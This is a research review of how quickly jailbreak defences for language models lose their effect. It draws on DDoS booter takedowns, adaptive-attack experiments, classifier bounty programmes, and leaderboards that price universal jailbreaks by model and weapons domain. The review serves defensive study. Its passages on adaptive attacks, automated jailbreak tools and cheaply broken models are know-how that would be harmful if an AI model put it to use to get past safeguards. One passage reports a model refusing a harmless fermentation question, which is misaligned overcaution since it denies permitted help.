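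In December 2018, an international police operation seized the websites of 15 large booters. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied traffic through two internet providers and a major exchange point, where networks connect to each other. They saw attacks fall only temporarily, and one booter quickly returned at a new web address.

A larger operation began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web addresses from 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effect in four datasets. Two came from HOPSCOTCH and AmpPot, networks of decoy servers that record attackers' attempts to use them. The third was customers' alerts supplied by NETSCOUT, a network security company, and the fourth was the attack counts that most booters publish. UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data, and booters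 commonly exploit UDP.

| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall | Fall allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPSCOTCH | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | 300,000 | 240,000 | 20% | 1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

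The last column converts the coefficients from Vu and colleagues' statistical model into percentages. The estimates are imprecise, and for HOPSCOTCH the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 62%. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the closures may have reduced attacks by less than the percentages in the table. The effect was brief in every dataset. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, roughly as long as they took after the 2018 closures, and the HOPSCOTCH count then rose above its earlier level.

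The FBI seized another 13 addresses from 11 booters in May 2023. This time Vu and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in any dataset. All 11 booters returned, half of them within 42 hours. After the first round, only 25 of the 48 ever returned, half of those within 19 hours. The second round may have failed because the less committed sellers had already left and the others were better prepared. It was also much smaller, so it isn't a fair test of whether closures lose their effect.

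The booters that returned after the first round attracted 80–90% fewer visits than before, yet the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to small new booters. Former customers may have moved to them, or new customers may have replaced those who quit. Only about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than one, so many customers may not have known where else to go. Some apparently didn't notice the closures, and their software kept sending attack requests to the seized sites for months. We therefore can't tell from total attacks what proportion of customers moved, and a count of jailbreaks before and after a patch would have the same limitation.

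From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought adverts that appeared when people searched for booters (websites that sell denial-of-service attacks) and warned that the attacks were illegal. For a few thousand pounds, the campaign stopped the growth of attacks on British targets for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. In 2022 the agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, but visits to them largely stopped after about a week.

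Closing a booter is more like banning a jailbreak seller's account than patching a model. The police removed the seller, but the method of attack still worked, so another seller could offer it immediately. A patch makes the method less likely to work. The six-week recovery is therefore a poor guide to how long a patch will last, but it suggests that banning sellers achieves little while others can offer the same jailbreak.

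Police closed 27 more booters in December 2024. *From Mirai to Gorilla*, by Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues, describes another attack-for-hire service that operated from autumn 2024 to summer 2025. In *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), Vu and colleagues write that police probably cannot eliminate booters. They would consider it a success if booters changed from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals.

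### Which predictions the evidence supports

The evidence best supports partial displacement, but mostly for crimes committed in physical places. Attacks from booters returned to their old level within weeks, as they would under complete displacement, although new customers could also explain the return. Partial displacement is therefore a less secure prediction for jailbreaks than the reviews of ordinary crime suggest.

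Research on shoplifters and research on booter services both support the prediction that many offenders copy a few innovators. Shoplifters pass on what they hear, and booter services exist because most of their customers could not carry out the attacks themselves. In neither case did researchers count how many people had invented a method, so the size of the innovating group is unknown.

These studies barely test whether preventive measures become obsolete. Shoplifters' indifference to cameras is consistent with obsolescence, but the researchers did not interview comparable shoplifters when cameras were new. None of the studies compared how long broad and narrow measures lasted under similar attack, so the prediction that broad measures last longer remains untested.

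As with card fraud, the race over booters remained open-ended despite steady losses, at least while the police campaign continued. The number of attacks returned to roughly its old level, but police kept trying new tactics and some sellers kept spare web addresses ready for the next seizure. We can't tell from this evidence whether the race would settle under stable conditions, because conditions kept changing.

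## Laboratory experiments on attack and defence

Evaluations of crime prevention rarely last long enough to show a measure becoming obsolete. With language models, researchers can attack the same safeguard thousands of times, change it and attack it again. They can also control how much the attackers know and how many tries they get.

### Fixed tests and persistent attackers

Researchers usually test a defence by sending the model a fixed list of jailbreaks, with and without the defence, and comparing how many succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them over 90% of the time. Most of these defences had stopped almost every attack in their original tests.

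Researchers had seen this before with adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* described how to get round 13 published defences. The designers of those defences had already tested them against attacks adapted to them, but not thoroughly enough.

Some researchers still test defences only against fixed lists of attacks. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) tested an automatically learned defence against 22 types of attack on 33 open-weight models. On a scale where 10 means full compliance with the harmful request, the most common score fell from 10 to 2. They do not claim that the defence would hold against someone who knew how it worked and adapted to it.

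In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how an attacker's persistence affects the success of jailbreaks. They used 300 harmful requests and two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the fixed test, each request was tried once. In the other test, a second language model acted as the attacker and could rewrite its prompt up to ten times. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

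| Defence | Qwen, fixed test | Qwen, ten tries | Llama, fixed test | Llama, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| User's text marked as data, not instructions | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both of these, plus a check of the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Most of the rise on Qwen came from repeated tries rather than from learning what had gone wrong. In a sample of 100 requests against the strongest defence, the fixed test succeeded on 11 and the ten-try attacker on 48. An attacker that could not see the model's replies still succeeded on 41. If each try had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten tries would succeed about 64% of the time. The actual rate was 45%, which suggests that some requests are much harder to get through than others.

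The fixed test was also a poor guide to choosing a defence. On Llama, the reminder and the marking performed almost equally in that test, but with ten tries the marking failed about twice as often as the reminder.

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks overstates how long the defence will last, because the attacks can't change in response. The test measures how well the defence handles existing attacks, but not how soon someone will find one that works. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment, attacking one request took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

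Many of these failures are what Ekblom calls design failures. People were rewording refused requests long before anyone built these defences, so a defence that ten rewordings can beat was weak from the start rather than becoming obsolete.

Stronger protection also brought more false refusals relative to the attacks it prevented. Bayoumi and colleagues counted refusals of harmless prompts that had been written to look harmful. On Qwen, successful attacks fell by 11.7 points for each extra percentage point of these false refusals with the reminder, but by only 2.9 points with the strongest defence. A trade-off like this could lead a developer to stop adding protection, as in the game of cost and value.

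An earlier design was meant to save money by defending only the requests that a classifier judged risky. The classifier judged 116 of the 300 harmful requests to be safe, and these produced 73% of the successful attacks. Like Britain's older cars, these requests had no protection, but the attacker didn't need to search for them.

### Patching from one example

If attackers will always find some way through, a developer can concentrate on patching quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could patch a jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. For each of six known strategies, the researchers prepared two sets of attacks, one of the same kind as the examples and one using a variant. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the examples for each strategy, and the researchers used these to retrain a classifier that screened requests.

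With one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same kind of attack by 99.6% and that of the variants by 93.6%. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. Without them, about 12% of all attacks still succeeded after the patch, compared with 1.3% with them. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Peng and colleagues also tried a narrower patch, a set of text patterns that matched known attacks. It worked well against attacks similar to the examples but lost much more of its effect against the variants.

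The experiment favours the developer in two ways. It starts when the developer already has an example of the jailbreak, so it leaves out the time needed to detect it, which may be most of the delay. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the attack until it got past the patch. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the patching worked might design attacks to evade it.

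They also note that rapid patching is a poor defence when a single answer could do great harm. It works better when misuse takes many exchanges, or when attackers tend to test a jailbreak on something mild first, because the developer then has time to respond.

### How detectors age

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how well a jailbreak detector works if it is never updated. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones dating from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's prompts. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

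The detector still caught almost 95% of jailbreaks at the end. But a persistent attacker picking jailbreaks at random would have needed only about 18 tries to get one past it, compared with about 500 at the start.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week, treating its own classifications as correct. With the threshold set to flag one harmless request in 1,000, this reduced the missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Paying people to label every request would have done no better. The method worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, so the detector could usually detect them and learn from them. The method did worse when the detector started with only a week of labelled data.

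It also did badly against two types of automated attack that were not in the data, catching only 10% and 14% of the successful ones. Another detector, which Piet and colleagues call active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It tests whether a suspected jailbreak makes a model answer other harmful requests, and ignores the jailbreak's wording. Its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months, but it missed more ordinary jailbreaks than the retrained detector.

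The data are partly simulated. Most of the prompts came from 76 jailbreaks on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues assumed that novices would choose the most popular jailbreaks and that experienced users would choose those gaining votes fastest. They therefore built in the assumption that many people copy a few innovators, so the study can't be used as evidence for it.

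Nobody in the study was trying to beat this detector. Jailbreaks changed partly because companies were training their models to resist the old ones, and this change made the detector less effective. An attacker who targeted the detector would probably have weakened it faster.

### A defence that writes its own rules

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that updates itself while in use. When a jailbreak succeeds, a language model writes a rule describing the method of attack, regardless of the harmful topic. The system stores the rule and applies it to later requests that seem to use the same method.

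The defence started with no rules, and the researchers sent four types of attack to Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview in batches of 20. After the first batch, almost no attacks succeeded. On two small open-weight models, the success rate of the most effective type fell from 57–58% to below 2%, counting the attacks that succeeded before the defence had learned anything. The defence made replies take 43% longer and tripled the number of calls to the model. The defended models scored within about two points of the undefended ones on ordinary tests of knowledge and mathematics.

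These results are impressive, but the simulated attackers kept using the same type of attack after it had stopped working, when a person would have tried something else. Hu and Hooi report that the defence also held against an attack that combined several methods to avoid the defence's rules. They did not test attacks spread over many exchanges, and the system can't yet remove old rules or resolve conflicts between rules.

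### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Testers have attacked Anthropic's constitutional classifiers for far longer than any of the defences above. Anthropic trains the classifiers using a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that describe what they should allow and block. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.

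Anthropic has a language model without safety training use a set of rules to write thousands of harmless and harmful requests, with answers. It then varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and has a model write further attacks. It trains one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the model's answer as it appears, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the rules and generate new training data, which fits Ekblom's advice to make products easy to upgrade.

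*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two versions of the defence. The company invited 405 people to attack one of them, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype was far too strict to sell, because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

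The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading, for example with long answers that scored points without being especially useful. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Ekblom warned about this kind of weakness, using the example of a strong lock on a weak door frame.

The improved version cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and required almost a quarter more computing power. It was practical to use because it raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The jailbreak figures came from automated tests, which included unfamiliar techniques and attacks designed to beat classifiers. These figures are weaker evidence than the prototype's 3,000 hours of testing because no attacker in the automated tests could respond to a refusal by trying something new.

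In February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a model protected by these classifiers, and one participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for weaknesses in the previous generation of classifiers. Testers found that they could exploit the use of separate classifiers for requests and answers, because the one reading the answers could not see the requests. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both, then reduced the computation needed by screening conversations in two stages.

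In the table, a jailbreak is serious if, on more than five of eight questions, it extracted at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and universal if it did so on all eight. The computation required is shown relative to the previous generation.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts per serious jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks found | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
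|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 114,000 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together are convincingly better than the old one, with 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. But the testing doesn't show that the final version is the hardest to break. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on it, and they would have found one or two at the rate for the two systems before it.

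Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system. Outside experts did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the previous generation, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%. The paper emphasises a fall from 0.38%, but that figure comes from the 2025 study. The reduction in computing is much larger than the one-third fall in refusals and matters more for the arms race, because a developer can keep a safeguard running on every conversation if it needs little computing.

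Testers found no universal jailbreak for the 2025 prototype and four for its successor a year later. The prototype refused hundreds of times as much ordinary traffic, so the successor was probably easier to break from the day it was built, and the difference in results may not reflect obsolescence.

### What a jailbreak costs in ability

Breaking in rarely damages what a burglar steals, although a safe-breaker's explosives may burn some of the banknotes. Jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse, because a model may perform less well when it has to follow a request in a complicated disguise. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax.

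Earlier studies found that jailbreaks reduced models' performance by widely varying amounts. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks and measured losses from almost nothing to over 90%. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4. One cut the model's science score by more than half, and the other cut it by about a third. The team warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduced performance less.

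In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, shrinks as models improve. They tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its score on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort. One reason is that stronger models are better at understanding disguised requests.

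The tax was larger for questions that required more reasoning and for longer jailbreaks. A preliminary experiment with a longer practical task found an average loss of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the loss on the long projects that worry developers most. The questions were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assumed that jailbreaks would damage harmful answers just as much.

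Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so their average tax matters less than the tax on those that still do. Some elaborate disguises got 52–92% of harmful requests past the classifiers but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and colleagues published in early 2026, got 92–100% past and reduced ability by less than 5%. Making the attack better at evading the classifiers did not make the answers worse.

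Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. Their results also suggest that a skilled attacker has a reason to jailbreak the best model rather than switch to a weaker one. After a typical jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets of questions.

### Obsolescence and broad defences

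An ideal test of obsolescence would have equally skilled attackers attack the same safeguard at two dates. None of these experiments does this, but Piet and colleagues' test of an unchanged detector comes closest. It supports the prediction that an unattended safeguard loses its effect, but the decline was gradual, and weekly retraining almost eliminated it. A maintained safeguard can apparently keep up for as long as new attacks resemble old ones.

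Boundary Point Jailbreaking may show defences becoming obsolete faster. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak for the final version of Anthropic's classifiers. Four months later, Zhu and colleagues reported that this automated attack got at least 23 of 25 harmful requests past the classifiers Anthropic was then using. A new tool had defeated a defence that had resisted skilled people, much as the universal socket spanner defeated the odd-shaped bolts. However, Anthropic may have changed its classifiers between the two tests, and automated tools had already helped experts break the two-stage version.

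The evidence that broad defences last longer is encouraging but indirect. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier handled variants better than their text patterns did, and active monitoring caught more unfamiliar attacks than a detector that relied on wording. These experiments show that broader defences cover more attacks when tested. They should also last longer, since attackers have to search further, but nobody measured how long broad or narrow defences survived sustained attack.

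What a defence depends on seems to matter as much as its breadth, as it did with payment cards. Reminders and marking both depend on the model obeying an instruction, and on Qwen 73% of the requests that got past the marking also got past the reminder. Combining the two reduced successful attacks in the fixed test only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Adding a check of the answer, which doesn't depend on that instruction, reduced them to 9.7%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences which survive adaptive attacks tend to depend on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. Ekblom makes the same point with his example of encryption.

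Broad defences also carry the risk that Ekblom saw in uniform targets. One search with Boundary Point Jailbreaking produced 135 versions of the attack, which worked against all three Claude models that Anthropic protected with its classifiers. By contrast, in Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment, only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen also beat Llama behind the same defence when replayed once.

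### Motives, punishment and other models

Laboratory attackers have different goals from criminals. Sharma and colleagues paid testers once an answer had half as much detail as an unprotected model's, so the testers had little reason to improve it further. Someone who needed the information would have kept going. However, the testers were told which answers had met the standard, while a novice trying to make a weapon might not recognise a wrong answer.

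Laboratory experiments also remove the risk of punishment. Anthropic invited testers to attack its final version, and they made 198,000 attempts. If a developer banned every account after 100 blocked attempts, the same search would use up nearly 2,000 accounts. Attacks that need many attempts therefore look easier in the laboratory than they would be against a developer that enforced its rules.

Finally, none of these experiments let attackers switch models. With ten tries, Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 12% of requests against the best-defended Llama and on 74% against Qwen with no added defence. A criminal who could use either would choose Qwen, unless Llama's answers were much better. Researchers could study this choice by offering paid testers several models of different quality and letting them switch.

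## Repeated outside testing of deployed models

Laboratory experiments show what a defence can do, but developers keep changing the safeguards on the models they sell, so outside testers have begun to attack successive releases. Their results suggest that the best safeguards are getting harder to defeat, especially in biology, but that some developers' models are still easy to break.

### The UK AI Security Institute's search times

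By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The expert time needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, but this comparison covers only two systems, released six months apart. The institute calls them Model A and Model B and doesn't name their developers. Both searches targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. The jailbreaks were similarly effective, with success rates of 98% on Model A and 89% on Model B.

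Protection also varied widely between types of misuse and between models. On one model, testers needed 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of misuse. For biological misuse, they needed 30 minutes on one recent model and at least ten times as long on a recent model from another developer. They needed 20 minutes on an open-weight model.

More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute thinks a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

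The institute's own work may have contributed to the improvement. According to the British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. Developers that don't work with the institute may have improved less.

The institute doesn't appear to have published newer search times. The closest thing to an update is an estimate by Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, a California research nonprofit that tests safeguards. In the 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he said a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

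### What two or three points can say about a trend

Two search times are weak evidence of a trend because luck affects both. If each search were like buying lottery tickets until one wins, and both models were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least ten times as long as the first in 9% of cases, and at least 42 times as long in 2%. Model B was therefore probably harder to break, but the true ratio of average search times could plausibly be anywhere from just over 1 to more than 1,000. Skill makes real searches less random than a lottery, so the uncertainty is probably smaller.

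The two times also measure different tasks, since Model A's 10 minutes were spent copying a jailbreak and Model B's 7 hours were spent inventing one.

Extending the trend gives absurd results. Two more increases of the same size would bring the search time to about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, a year after Model B's release. Gleave's estimate of weeks is far lower, though it also suggests that the best safeguards are improving. That estimate can't serve as a third data point because it comes from a different team, covers different models and isn't a measured time.

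More frequent tests help separate trends from noise. F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, scored models every month from February to May 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score stayed between 96.45 and 98.43, while a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro moved by 55.7 points. Testing that Gemini model only twice could have shown a large trend or none, depending on the months.

F5 tested six dated Claude releases, which should not have changed between tests, and each one's score moved by less than 2.5 points over three or four months. This is slight evidence against rapid obsolescence. But four months is short, and a standard test doesn't show what someone determined to break a particular model could do.

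### How FAR.AI prices a jailbreak

FAR.AI published its *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026. Its researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. They chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The leaderboard counts a candidate as universal if it gets detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

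Finding a working jailbreak costs roughly the price of one attempt times the number of candidates an attacker must try times the number of attempts per candidate. For example, if an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in 50 works and each takes 20 attempts to check, the total is $50. FAR.AI assumes that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining candidates on about 100 requests.

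| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost per random find | Cost of finding one in a chosen domain, except biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | over $14,200 |

The finding that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 uses the average cost per jailbreak, which is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak, in a particular domain, would pay the higher price in the last column, which for Gemini is just over $300 even in the cheapest domain.

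FAR.AI's limited search found no universal jailbreak of this type for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but one could still exist. FAR.AI therefore calculated the highest success rate that was still plausible after that result and used it to estimate a minimum cost. It is 95% confident that finding such a jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200.

In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as extracting harmful information in every domain, but no attack on that model reached the 75% standard in biology. Gleave thinks biology is better protected because developers started there and because harmful biology questions are easier to separate from harmless ones.

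FAR.AI also tested some earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the test is too easy to show whether their successors are better. Ten of the expert's candidates worked as universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains, so its developer had apparently fixed only biology.

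The prices depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the quick check on eight requests, the typical price for Gemini rises from $393 to about $3,300, although the ranking of the models stays the same. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because they would have cost too much at this scale. Its automated grader missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low.

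### Cisco's biological-weapon queries

Cisco's results look much worse. Its researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from July. Cisco sells AI security, so it benefits when companies doubt models' built-in safeguards. The results may still be right, but readers need the details of the tests to judge them.

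The article's headline also gives a success rate of 88%, which probably doesn't refer to biological weapons. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report from May by Conley and Chang (2026), has the same figure as its highest rate, and it covered many kinds of harmful content, including hate speech and profanity. Grok 4.1 Fast had that rate with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on cut the rate to 43%.

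The May report compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. The attacks' success rate rose from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4 and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Three Amazon models resisted attacks better in conversations than with single prompts, so persistence doesn't always help the attacker.

Several differences could make Cisco's results look worse than FAR.AI's. Cisco's May report covered older models and tested them without the filters that a finished product may add. Cisco's attackers could also adapt, while FAR.AI's could not. The largest difference was that Cisco counted individual successes, while FAR.AI required one method to work on three quarters of the requests in a domain. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 76% of the time, but a method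 that works on only a quarter of requests falls far short of FAR.AI's standard. Claude Fable 5's success in FAR.AI's test is therefore consistent with no model being fully resistant.

Developers also disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Gleave says that FAR.AI has reported similar jailbreaks to different developers, and that one treated the problem as a top priority while another said it was not on its roadmap. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common severity scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale would grade jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use.

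### Results since July

Later tests still show large differences between developers. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, as FAR.AI had. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards of newer models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. At those rates, an attacker seeking help with biological weapons would need about 34 attempts on average for one success against Astra and 16 against Neon. A single success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these numbers can't extend FAR.AI's or the institute's series.

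In November 2026, Gray Swan also held a public contest in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of participants (1,179) succeeded at least once, averaging 133 successes each. This fits the prediction that a minority of people find most jailbreaks, though some of the others may hardly have tried.

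A developer can also make its model harder to jailbreak by having it refuse more harmless questions. Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and it treated this as a sensitive biology question and passed him to a less capable model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. Search times and prices don't measure refusals of harmless requests, so they can't show whether a developer improved its classifier or only made it stricter.

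### Hours and dollars as measures of effort

Expert hours and dollars measure different obstacles. Anyone with a bank card can pay for attempts, but an unskilled attacker can't easily get an expert's help. As a rough comparison, if an expert's time costs $150 an hour, the institute's searches would cost $25 for Model A and $1,050 for Model B, and two weeks of full-time work would cost $12,000. That is less than FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200, so hiring an expert could be cheaper than random search against the best-protected models.

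Both measures apply only to the first person to find a jailbreak. If that person spends $14,200 and shares the result with 1,000 people, the cost works out to $14.20 per recipient. The cost of discovery affects how often new jailbreaks appear, but the amount of misuse also depends on how freely people share them and how soon the developer patches them. By the open-time formula, a model is open most of the time if patching takes weeks, even when finding a jailbreak takes 7 hours.

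Whether a price deters people depends on what they expect to gain. A curious teenager might not spend $58, while a ransomware gang could easily afford $14,200. So could many of the novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who have up to $30,000. FAR.AI also warns that its figures are not market prices. It assumes that the attacker already has the toolkit and leaves out the cost of building it.

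Neither measure includes the cost of losing accounts. Gleave thinks bans are currently a weak deterrent because resellers make replacement accounts cheap. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit. If each ban cost the attacker a $50 deposit, a search that used up 20 accounts would cost $1,000 more, even though the classifier would be no harder to beat.

### When attackers have AI tools

AI tools can replace hours of expert work with computing and fees for using the model. A tool like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026, could sharply reduce the expert time needed to get past a safeguard, even if the safeguard hadn't changed. The dollar cost might rise at first, because the tool makes many attempts, and then fall as the tool improves.

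The hours testers need to find a jailbreak in each successive model are hard to interpret unless testers say which tools they used. If the hours rise while testers' tools improve, safeguards have improved by more than the hours indicate. If testers work by hand while criminals use automated tools, criminals need less effort than the hours indicate. Testers could separate the effect of better tools from that of better safeguards by attacking each new model twice, once with last year's tools and once with the latest.

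FAR.AI's results suggest how much difference better tools could make. The expert's candidates worked 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6% and 2% for the random ones. An AI tool that chose as well as the expert would need only about a twelfth as many candidates as random selection on Grok and a twenty-sixth as many on Gemini. A beginner could then find a new jailbreak with little effort and without copying one, which would undermine the prediction that a few people innovate and many copy.

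Developers can run the same automated searches before release, and FAR.AI argues that they can easily patch the weaknesses a cheap search can find. Gleave worked on attacks of this kind for a decade, mostly convinced that defenders could not win. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over a long conversation, because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating through thousands of words without triggering any monitor. He is less optimistic about requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses, which are common in cybersecurity.

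### Strong and weak safeguards on sale together

Differences between developers' safeguards matter more to many attackers than the strength of the best safeguard. For an attacker who could use any of the four models FAR.AI tested, the relevant price is the lowest one. If the average price of breaking Grok rose tenfold, to $580, that attacker could switch to Gemini for $278. Making Claude Fable 5 twice as hard to break would not affect them.

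Criminological theory therefore predicts displacement towards the weaker models, as when British thieves turned to older cars after steering locks became standard only on new ones. The displacement should be partial, because some people will give up and those who need the most capable model will keep attacking it. The strongest safeguards may seem to last longer partly because casual attackers have gone elsewhere.

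In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind proprietary ones. If the gap stays that short, a strong safeguard on the best model mainly delays misuse until an unprotected model can do the same job. The institute sees value in the delay because it gives society time to prepare.

FAR.AI's researchers switched to open-weight models to rate the harmful requests for the leaderboard because proprietary models often refused. They had a legitimate purpose, but a criminal could make the same switch.

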